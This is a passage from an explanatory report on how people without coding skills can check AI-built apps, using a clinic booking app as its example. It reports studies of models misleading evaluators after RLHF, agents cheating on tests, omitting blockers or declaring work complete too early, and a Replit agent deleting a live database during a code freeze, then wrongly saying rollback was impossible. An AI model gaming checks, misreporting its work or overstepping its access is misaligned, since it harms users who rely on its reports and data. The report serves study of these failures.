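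A more neutral question would be, "Which accounts can open patient 1041's record, and how did you test that?" Suppose the agent then finds half of the faults and still gives the all-clear to 98% of the sound apps. It would give the all-clear to 150 faulty apps instead of 270, and an all-clear would lower the probability of a fault to 18%. These figures are illustrative, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security doesn't measure how much neutral wording helps. Neutral wording also can't replace a test that the agent never ran.

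User complaints are a poor guide to how common sycophancy is. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, described in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 328 as sycophancy and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports. More importantly, people can report only what they notice, so someone who believes a flattering answer won't report it. The published reports come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where many users are programmers, so they show little about what happens to people without a technical background.

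### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

Sycophancy comes partly from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If the raters tend to miss certain mistakes, the first model may learn to make those mistakes instead of others.

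Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. For the programming part, they compared a small coding model's work before and after further training. In a pilot, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, so the researchers used an automatic stand-in for human ratings that rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

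Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from both versions of the model. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version had written each program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
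| Wrong programs that the students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after the model was trained, although the programs were correct only slightly more often. The second row covers problems that both versions of the model got wrong. The detection rate d in the formula N × p × (1 − d) fell from about 0.70 to 0.52, so the students would accept about 62% more wrong programs if the total number of wrong programs stayed the same.

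Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, though with so few people the increase only just reached statistical significance. Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues give several reasons why the later programs were more convincing. Wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first. The later programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first. They were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so students relied more on their tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the later one passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier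 one passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Tangled code would make little difference to the clinic manager, who can't read code anyway. But a program that handles only simple cases would also fool a manager who tests it with two or three ordinary bookings. Training like this might therefore add fewer errors for non-programmers than it did for the students, though non-programmers would make more errors to begin with. The study did not test this, and Wen and colleagues suggest repeating it with both less and more capable evaluators.

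Like the manager, the evaluators in the other half of the study were judging an argument in ordinary language. Most of these 35 people described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, using the passage and the model's argument. Training with one reward raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training with another, based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics", but the model had made up the statistics.

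This is direct evidence that a model's explanations can become more convincing to people after training even when its answers are no better. But the task was reading comprehension, and a manager who receives an agent's summary can also try the app, usually without a three-minute limit.

The study does not show that RLHF always has this effect. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct instead of for passing the simplest checks, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The automatic reward for programming was a stand-in for people's ratings, though a fairly good one, since it correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Still, the models were small by today's standards and wrote solutions to short puzzles, so the percentages don't measure how often a current agent's app would mislead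 people.

### Agents that cheat on the check

More recent studies have found that leading models exploit weak checks even when the experimenters haven't trained them to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. "Reward hacking" here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any other agents' work to copy. A user who tells an agent to keep going until the tests pass gives it a rather similar instruction.

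Cheating also spread between agents. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. If several agents work on the clinic's app and all report success, the manager should not count their reports as independent evidence, because the agents may all have copied one agent's shortcut.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether asking agents not to cheat would stop them. The study gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published answers, and others had read the answer from the system that ran the test. Stricter instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned of automatic failure, reduced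 the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

A booking app has no published answer for an agent to look up, so these rates may not apply to the clinic. The result still suggests that it is worthwhile for a manager to add "don't take shortcuts" to a prompt, but that the manager can't assume it worked.

Both studies measured how agents behaved, but neither measured whether a person would have believed them. Even specialists have trouble detecting this kind of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to find it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The clinic's app has no planted loopholes, so the manager can't check for cheating this way.

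### How reliable agents' reports are now

How often agents cheat now depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates for individual models are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the best and worst models.

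People without a technical background may find little use for these figures. Someone who builds an app through a website may not know which model the website uses or notice when it switches to another. A low rate also adds up over many tasks. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of ordinary tasks and each task were independent, a person who gave it 100 tasks would have about a 55% chance of receiving at least one cheated result.

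Gray Swan measures cheating, which is not the same as false reporting. An agent can take a shortcut and admit it. It can also make an honest mistake, such as reporting that the clinic's login works without having thought to check who can open which record. The manager can't tell from the report whether the agent made an honest mistake or took a deliberate shortcut. Such mistakes may well be more common than cheating, given how often agents in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* wrote programs that worked but were insecure.

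An agent's omissions can matter as much as its errors. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the job had succeeded.

OpenAI found a similar problem in the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Other companies that build products on the same models may need to add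 similar instructions.

A model can therefore cheat very rarely and still give an incomplete account of its work. The omissions need not be deliberate, although OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a related complaint from early testers, that the models declared tasks complete too early, and OpenAI's response that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

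Some recent evidence is more encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But models may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

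None of these tests shows how much harm an incomplete report does to users with different technical backgrounds, but an example shows how the harm could differ. Suppose the clinic's app should email patients to confirm their appointments, but the agent doesn't have the password for the clinic's email account. It writes temporary code that displays "Confirmation sent" without sending anything, and reports that the booking feature is complete. A developer who reads the diff, perhaps because they already doubt agents' claims, could notice that the code never contacts an email service. The manager reads the report, makes a trial booking and sees the message on the screen. The message seems to confirm the report, but the same agent produced both, so the manager would have to check the patient's inbox to find out that no email had arrived.

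## What has gone wrong in deployed software that nobody inspected

Patients will soon complain if the clinic's confirmation emails never arrive, but the clinic's staff may not notice that strangers can read its records until one of those strangers gets in touch. Most of the evidence about such faults in AI-built software therefore comes from outsiders who went looking for them, many of whom sell security services.

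### Company records on public web pages

In May 2026 RedAccess, an Israeli security company, reported that people using AI coding tools were putting private business records on the open web. It had been investigating "shadow AI", employees' unauthorised use of AI, for its customers. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 (another prompt-based app builder) and Netlify (a web host). Axios itself confirmed several exposures, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. RedAccess also listed a hospital app that held patient complaints, staff schedules and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

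Suppose a hospital employee built an app like that one. Some of the tools made every new app public unless the user changed a setting, and the employee doesn't know the setting exists. They never asked for a login page, so the agent didn't write one. Anyone with the app's address can now read the complaints. Google and other search engines had indexed many of the apps RedAccess found, so a stranger without the address might find the app by searching for the hospital's name.

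The employee sees nothing wrong, because the app works for them and their colleagues just as it would if only colleagues could open it. To discover the problem, they would have to open the link as somebody who should be kept out, which is an odd thing to do unless they already suspect that the app lets everyone in. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, told Axios that his mother vibe codes with Lovable and that he doubts "she will think about role-based access", meaning rules that give different people different rights.

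News reports gave different counts of the apps that exposed data. Axios wrote that about 5,000 of the 380,000 items contained sensitive corporate data. *WIRED*, as PPC Land summarises it, reported more than 5,000 apps with essentially no security or login, of which close to 2,000 seemed to reveal private data. Futurism's *Open Door Policy* puts that share at 40%, which is consistent with *WIRED*'s figures. The simplest way to reconcile the Axios and *WIRED* reports is to assume that both mean the same 5,000 or so apps and that Axios overstated how many contained sensitive data. RedAccess would then have found 380,000 public items, including about 5,000 apps with essentially no protection, and about 2,000 of those apps appeared to leak private data. This is a guess, since neither report gives all three numbers. Later summaries have used the larger count. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive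 Data Due to Poor Security*, for example, says that over 5,000 apps exposed sensitive data.

On either count, the leaking apps are a small share of the 380,000 public items, 0.5% or 1.3%. Most of those items were presumably meant to be public, like any other website. RedAccess's total leaves out apps their owners had made private, so these percentages aren't the share of all AI-built apps that leak.

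The companies stressed this last point. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public apps being accessible is "expected behavior" and that users can change the setting with one click. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Both Base44 and Lovable complained that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Masad said it had given Replit only 24 hours' notice before going to the press. Netlify did not reply to Axios.

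They are right that viewing an open web page is not a break-in. But some of the apps Axios saw went offline within days, after RedAccess or the reporters alerted the companies, which suggests that at least those owners had not meant to publish them. An option that takes a single click also helps only people who know it exists.

The same thing happened with another tool six months later. In November 2026 the security company Claroc reported that 35,578 apps made with Grok Build opened without a sign-in (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*). Many were harmless, but one contained the clinical briefing of a patient in intensive care.

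### An open database behind a login page

An app with a working login page can still give its data to strangers. Many Lovable apps store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) explains that these apps contact the database directly from the visitor's browser, using a key that anyone can find in the page's source code. The key is supposed to be public. Rules inside the database, called row-level security, keep visitors from seeing each other's data. If those rules are missing or too broad, a stranger can copy the key and use it to request everyone's records.

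A builder who tests such an app with an ordinary account may see only that account's records, because the app's screens request only those. A stranger can bypass the screens and request other accounts' records directly.

Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, looked for this problem with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. In a public archive of web pages it found 159,041 Lovable projects, of which 34,545 used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 returned database entries to the researchers without a login. This need not be a fault, since a shop has to show its catalogue to everyone. But in 7,403 cases the entries included email addresses. Crissy Field does not call this a leak rate, because some of those will be public contact addresses or test data. Other finds are harder to excuse, such as more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and a forum's 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages.

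The archive is not a representative sample of Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security checks. Lovable called the problem industry-wide. It had already responded similarly to a 2025 vulnerability record, which states that missing database rules let strangers read or change data on sites built with Lovable. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) notes that Lovable disputes the record because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Deng and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a mismatch because it makes the person least able to judge security responsible for it.

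In September 2026 another security company, UpGuard, published a search that was not limited to Lovable. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in and that more than half held personal data. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page that advertises a rival scanner, adds that UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites, so roughly 5% were open. UpGuard asked each site for a table called "users", so it could have missed open tables with other names.

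UpGuard blames the leaks on apps that AI agents built, but people who write their own code use Supabase too. Agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026). Nobody has published separate leak rates for those databases and the other 40%.

### An audit of 200 published apps

These searches could only find faults that show from outside. Deng and colleagues had the source code, so they could look for many more.

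The researchers began with 74,800 projects on GitHub that had traces of Claude Code or Lovable, such as a settings folder that Claude Code creates. They removed very small and very large projects, and those without a proper description. They counted a project as vibe-coded only if its first commit came from an AI and AI had written at least 90% of its commits and 90% of its lines. This left 9,041 projects, nearly all of them web apps. Of the web apps, 984 were live on the internet, and the researchers drew 200 of these at random.

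Four AI auditors (two agents, each run with two different sets of security instructions) then examined each app and produced 11,150 reports in total. After merging duplicates and keeping only flaws that the AI had introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live app, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

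Of the 200 apps, 182 had at least one confirmed flaw, or 91%. The median among those was six. The reviewers rated 18.5% of the flaws critical, 47.3% high, 24.9% medium and 9.4% low. The five most common kinds were:

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Share of all flaws | Share of apps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The app doesn't properly check who may see or change something | 28.6% | 64.0% |
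| Injection | The app treats text from a visitor as a command or as part of its own page | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failure | The app doesn't properly check who somebody is | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failure | The app leaves passwords or other secrets readable | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | The app or its server has unsafe settings | 9.1% | 36.5% |

In one app, the agent made a new part of the program reject requests without a valid key, but it left 11 older functions open to anyone. An owner who had asked for protection and then tried the new part would have found the check working, and could easily have been misled into thinking the whole app was protected. Deng and colleagues traced 110 flaws to incomplete changes of this kind.

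The median length of these 9,041 apps was 8,254 lines of code, and the median time from first commit to last was just over eight days. Deng and colleagues conclude that careful human review before release was unlikely, though they did not ask the builders.

The confirmation process is the study's greatest strength. Two outside specialists also audited 20 of the apps without seeing the results and found nothing that the researchers had missed. The sample is weaker because it contains only apps whose owners had published the code on GitHub, and nobody knows whether these are better or worse than the rest. An attacker who can't read the source code would also have more trouble finding many of the flaws.

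The 91% figure and UpGuard's 5% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Symbiotic Security, which sells security tools, scanned 1,072 sites and got both a very high fault rate and a very low one, depending on what it counted as a fault.

| Source of the figure | Apps or sites checked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 | Any security flaw | 98% |
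| Deng and colleagues | 200 | Any flaw that two reviewers judged exploitable | 91% |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 | A flaw in access control | 64% |
| KIberblick, on Crissy Field | 34,545 | Database entries with email addresses load without a login | 21% |
| Abbi Labs, on UpGuard | About 300,000 | A stranger can read the "users" table | 5% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 | A stranger can read whole tables | 4% |

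For someone like the clinic manager, who wants to know whether a stranger could simply download the patient list, the last few rows are probably a better guide than the first two. Those figures are still high for medical records. They also leave out a fault that the 64% includes, where a patient logs in properly and then opens somebody else's record. A scan from outside without an account would not find it.

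None of these studies measured how often criminals took the data. *Handelsblatt* reported that thieves could have been exploiting the Lovable apps for at least a year, but did not show that they had.

### The agent that deleted a live database

Leaks don't show on the owner's screen. In July 2025, a Replit user knew at once that something had gone wrong, but had little information about it beyond the agent's own account.

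Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an app with Replit's agent for nine days. On 18 July he posted on X that Replit had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin published screenshots of the agent's messages from afterwards. The messages, quoted in SFist (2025), called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show every proposed change first. They are poor evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write an explanation that sounds right, and panic sounds right because people who break things often do panic.

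In a reply on X, Masad confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said that this should never be possible. A production database holds the real data, and developers normally try out changes on a separate copy. Replit announced that it would now keep the two apart. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to touch anything, but it evidently still had enough access to delete the live data, and he may well not have known that.

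The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Stack observes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. The guide used the term "development environment", so even a careful reader might have wondered whether the rollback covered the live data. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin eventually tried it anyway and got his data back. An interview with Masad in *Fast Company*, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, instead says that Replit was able to recover the data. The accounts differ on who restored it, but in both the agent was wrong. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists made-up test results and fake data from the same episode.

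Lemkin could find out that the agent was wrong about the rollback without reading code, but he had to know that the feature existed and distrust the agent enough to try it. Someone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand, or given up.

Some users will have no rollback to try. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with all the backups on the same storage volumes. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* reports that the deletion took one command and nine seconds.

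### Is lack of training to blame?

RedAccess, Crissy Field, UpGuard and Deng and colleagues all counted faults in apps, but none of them published results by the builders' technical background. Axios attributes these failures to people building software without knowing how, which is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. Descriptions of the builder's background differ even in the Replit case, where his identity is known. Fortune calls Lemkin's project "a software engineer's experiment", while *Fast Company* calls him an investor.

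Deng and colleagues provide one indirect comparison. They found that flaws were similarly common in apps built with Claude Code and Lovable, and that the same kinds tended to dominate. Claude Code started as a tool that people operate by typing commands, and it probably attracts more programmers than Lovable, which is aimed at people who don't code. If inexperience were the main cause of the flaws, you would expect the Claude Code apps to be much safer. The comparison is rough, because plenty of programmers use Lovable and the apps themselves may differ.

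The replay experiment, which recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws, varied the prompt as well as the model, and its results support the same conclusion. The flaw came back in 25.7% of runs with a short prompt of the kind a non-expert would write, and in 45.7% with a detailed prompt full of technical instructions. The agent seemed to follow the detailed instructions more literally and to use less of its own judgement about security. Adding that the code should be "ready for production", which anybody could type, reduced the rate to 11.0%. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped, and the flaw still came back in 23.8% of runs.

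The researchers wrote all the prompts, and nobody reviewed the code as an expert might have done, so this doesn't mean that experts build worse software. The experiment does show that agents introduce these flaws even when the request is reasonable.

Companies that employ professional developers also make these mistakes. In April 2026 a fault in Lovable's own platform let people read other users' source code, AI conversations and customer records, according to *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (OECD, 2026), although Lovable denied that there had been a data breach. *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how CitySourced, which supplies software to governments, left a database open to anyone with a browser. *Applebee's customer data exposed by password left in app* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the restaurant chain's app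 contained a password that gave access to customer data. None of these reports establishes whether AI wrote the faulty code, but misconfigured databases were a leading cause of leaks long before people could create an app by describing it in plain English. Agents may even have learned some of their mistakes from professionals, since they learn from public code that is full of common mistakes (Kemper, 2025, *When the Vibes Are Off*).

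There is no fair comparison with software that people wrote themselves. Deng and colleagues report broken access control in 64% of their apps, against 3.74% of the applications in OWASP's statistics, but they warn that the two figures aren't comparable because OWASP covers different software and finds flaws by different methods. Four AI auditors with the full source code would probably find plenty of flaws in ordinary business software too. Baumann and colleagues applied one tool to both AI-written and human-written code, and it flagged about four times as many possible weaknesses per line where agents had written nearly everything. This is better evidence that AI-written code is less secure, but it comes from developers who were sharing their coding sessions and doesn't cover people who can't program.

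To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask programmers and non-programmers to build the same app, have some of the programmers write it by hand, and audit all the results in the same way. For now, it seems most likely that agents introduce these faults whoever is using them, and that training affects whether anyone catches them before release. In the replay experiment, the flaw returned in 434 runs across all the conditions. In 90 of those, the agent recognised the risk but still produced the insecure code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A developer who reads the code might notice that comment, but the clinic manager would never open the file.

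## Ways to check software without reading its code

The clinic manager will never open the file containing the agent's warning, so any checks they do themselves have to work without reading the code. Professional testers also often run a program without looking inside it and compare what it does with what it should do. This comparison needs a source of right answers, which software engineers call an oracle. The manager is a very good oracle for appointment lengths but a poor one for database security.

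The methods below all try to raise verifiability, the agreement between a user's verdict and the truth, without teaching the user to code.

| Method | What the user supplies | What the user gets back | Clinic fault it can catch | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | A situation and the right result | A pass or a failure | Wrong appointment length, or open records if somebody tries them | Situations nobody thought of |
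| Comparison with known results | Past cases with trusted answers | Any differences | Wrong appointment length | No trusted answers exist |
| Visual preview | Their own judgement | A picture of the result | Wrong appointment length, if the picture shows it | Anything that isn't on the screen |
| Clarifying question | An answer | A program that fits the answer | Wrong appointment length | Questions the system never raises |
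| Review by a second AI | The program and the request | A list of suspected faults | Any of them, in principle | False alarms and shared blind spots |
| Security scan | The code or the web address | A list of warnings | A database that strangers can read | Rules specific to the clinic |
| Proof | A precise rule | A proof or a failed attempt | Open records, if the rule covers them | A rule that is too weak |

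### Acceptance tests and the second account

An acceptance test describes something a program must do for its user before the user will accept the program. For example, a test of a clinic's booking program might be "A new patient books at 10:00. The next free appointment is at 10:40." A clinic manager can write this test without knowing what a database is, and can run it by hand.

People can also ask the agent to turn a check into an automated test that runs after every change. This is worth doing because agents break things that used to work. In *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026), three AI systems built a scheduler for workshop speakers in which each speaker could have only one slot. After a later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot, all three dropped the limit of one slot per speaker.

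*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a professor of primary school studies with no background in software development, who co-wrote the paper, wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and got the tool to correct the bugs. The paper says this proves that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, but it covers only one person and one app, and few people write a specification first. A follow-up, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), sets out a testing method that it calls complete, but a tester who works from a specification has no reason to look for a rule that the specification leaves out.

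Access to patients' records could easily be such a rule. The manager can test it in about ten minutes:

1. Create two test patients, Ana and Ben, with made-up details, and log in as each of them in a separate browser.
2. As Ben, open his record and copy the page's web address.
3. As Ana, paste in that address. The app should refuse to show Ben's record.
4. As Ana, try to change or cancel Ben's appointment in the same way, if that page has its own address.
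5. Log Ana out and paste in the address again.
6. As Ben, check that his record still opens and that nothing in it has changed.

Without the last step, a refusal might only mean the page is broken for everyone. If Ana sees Ben's record, the app has the fault. A refusal is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the app's screens may block her while its database still answers direct requests. The manager would need technical help to test that.

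The manager knows that patients must not read each other's records, but may not know that a login page alone doesn't prevent it. The app seems to keep Ana's and Ben's records separate because Ana has no button that leads to Ben's, and no ordinary patient would paste in the web address of someone else's record. People also tend to test their own work under conditions that favour a good result. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) calls this confirmation bias and warns that it can invalidate the little testing that spreadsheet authors do.

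Devising this test takes programming knowledge, but running it doesn't, so a security specialist could write the six steps once for thousands of clinics to follow. An employer could also require them before approving an app. A checklist like this is probably the cheapest remedy for the open records, though it only covers faults that someone has listed.

### What worked for spreadsheet users

Researchers began working on this problem for spreadsheets in the 1990s, because people who write formulas rarely know how to test them. One wrong formula inflated the University of Toledo's projected revenue by $2.4 million (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006, *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*).

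In the method "What You See Is What You Test", the user ticks a value in a spreadsheet if it looks right for the numbers currently entered. The system works out which connections between cells produced that value, and the cells' borders turn from red towards blue as the user tests more of those connections. One example spreadsheet checks whether an order of pens and paper clips is within budget. When the user ticks the answer for one order, that cell's border turns only partly blue, because the formula has a separate branch for orders on the other side of the limit. Without reading the formula, the user can see that something is still untested.

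Users still had to think of numbers to try, so Fisher and colleagues had the system suggest some. Suggestions aimed at untested connections worked much better than random ones, but users still had to judge whether the result was right.

*End-User Software Engineering* summarises experiments by a group at Oregon State University. In one, six people with a "Help Me Test" feature did much better at a maintenance task than six without it. Those with the feature tried their own test values first and used it when they got stuck. In another, computer scientists added assertions to the spreadsheets beforehand, and people who had the assertions were significantly better at fixing bugs. Several of the studies used end users, which is rare in this field, but some had a dozen participants or fewer.

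*Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) tested a method closer to acceptance tests, in which users work out the expected values outside the spreadsheet and the system compares them with those in the spreadsheet. The 29 end users and 42 computer science students who took part found the method easy to learn, and it gave them a more realistic view of whether their spreadsheets were correct.

The planted assertions are the most promising model for the clinic, because someone who knows about access faults could supply the rule in advance. The coloured borders would help less, because they only show which existing formulas nobody has tested and can't reveal that an access check is missing.

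### When the same AI writes the code and the tests

Tests written by the agent are becoming more common, but they may not make the manager's own checks unnecessary. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) found tests in 52.8% of 335 GitHub projects whose owners described them as vibe-coded, compared with about 90% of popular projects. The share rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 57.4% in 2026, and reached 72.2% late in the year. The tests often arrived with the first commit, so in many projects the agent probably wrote both the code and the tests.

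Wang and colleagues argue that tests written this way are not independent evidence. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that every appointment lasts 20 minutes. It writes booking code to match, then a test that books a new patient and expects 20 minutes. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. To notice this, the manager has to read the test and decide whether it checks for what they want. Wang and colleagues call this "a lateral shift, not reduction" in the user's mental effort. They add that unit tests, which check small pieces of code, can be a poor fit for non-technical users.

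Tests can also copy a mistake from the code. Vir and colleagues point out that some test-writing tools start from the existing program, so their tests record what it does rather than what it should do. Such tests still help detect later changes. If the clinic's appointment length is correct today and a new feature changes it next month, the test will fail.

A manager can make the tests more independent of the coding agent in several ways. A different model can write them, since it may not make the same wrong assumption. If the tests are hidden from the coding agent, it can't tailor the program to pass them. Examples the manager writes before the agent starts reflect what the manager wants the program to do, which is what the tests should check.

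None of these checks reliably reveals that users can open records they shouldn't. A second model may miss the problem because it has probably learned from much the same public code and receives the same request, which doesn't specify who may open a record. Hidden tests help only if the person who wrote them thought of the access rule. The manager's examples are independent of the AI, but the manager may not think to try a second account.

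Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated errors, and a little arithmetic shows why they matter. Suppose that two AI reviewers each miss 40% of the apps with open records. If their misses were independent, both would miss 16% of these apps:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the apps that the first one missed, because the same apps are hard for both, the two together miss 32%:

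0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The second review then catches only a fifth of what the first reviewer missed, instead of three-fifths. These figures are illustrative, but they support combining checks that fail for different reasons. An AI reviewer and a manager with two test accounts will probably miss problems in the same apps less often than two AI reviewers would.

### Known results and pictures

People can check some programs against answers they already know are right. An accountant can run a new reconciliation script on last March's invoices and compare its total with the one the auditors approved. The clinic manager can enter a past week from the paper diary and see whether the app fits the same appointments into the same days. If the week included new patients, the wrong appointment length should show up.

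People seldom compare a program's output with an earlier result, even when they know how to program. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 accounts of how researchers had checked AI-written code. In 52.8% of them, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked without errors, but only 7.5% described comparing its output with an earlier result, and 2.8% mentioned a set of tests. Some of the researchers may have had no earlier result to use, because their work often produces new ones.

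When the correct answer isn't known, a person can sometimes check how two of the program's answers relate. Entering the same invoices in a different order should not change the total, and adding a $100 invoice should raise it by $100. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It suits people with domain expertise, who often know such relations, but a program can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. For example, a script that leaves out the same invoice every time would pass both checks.

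A visual preview requires even less of the user. Wang and colleagues propose that agents choose what to show according to the task and the person, for example a picture of a web page, or a short summary of how a data analysis dealt with missing values. The clinic's agent could show a sample week as a calendar, where the user could see that a new patient's appointment is the same length as everybody else's. To help the user check who can access records, it could show the app as Ana sees it when she asks for Ben's record. This proposal has not been tested, and the agent would have to choose to show that screen.

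Research on related aids has mostly involved people who can read code. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which continuously showing a program's values as it ran made AI-written code easier to check. But the participants could read and edit the code, which was all in one file. The paper also describes an assistant that researchers developed by studying spreadsheet users. It translates its code back into an ordinary-language statement of what it is about to do. Virk and Liu cite work in which splitting an AI's spreadsheet formula into helper columns made mistakes easier to diagnose. Both spreadsheet aids work because a spreadsheet shows its intermediate results, which an app usually hides.

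### Questions that separate one program from another

The manager doesn't have to think of every test if the system can find the points where their request was ambiguous. TiCoder, a research system from 2022, does this by having a language model write several versions of a program and several tests. It runs every test on every version, then shows the user the test that splits the versions most evenly. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the score for a test as:

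score = (smaller of the numbers that pass and fail) / (larger of the two)

Suppose the agent drafts six versions of the clinic's booking code, and three give new patients 20 minutes while three give them 40. A test that books a new patient scores 3/3 = 1, the highest possible. The system might ask the manager, "A new patient books at 10:00. Is the next free appointment at 10:20?" The manager answers no, and the system discards the three versions that give new patients 20 minutes.

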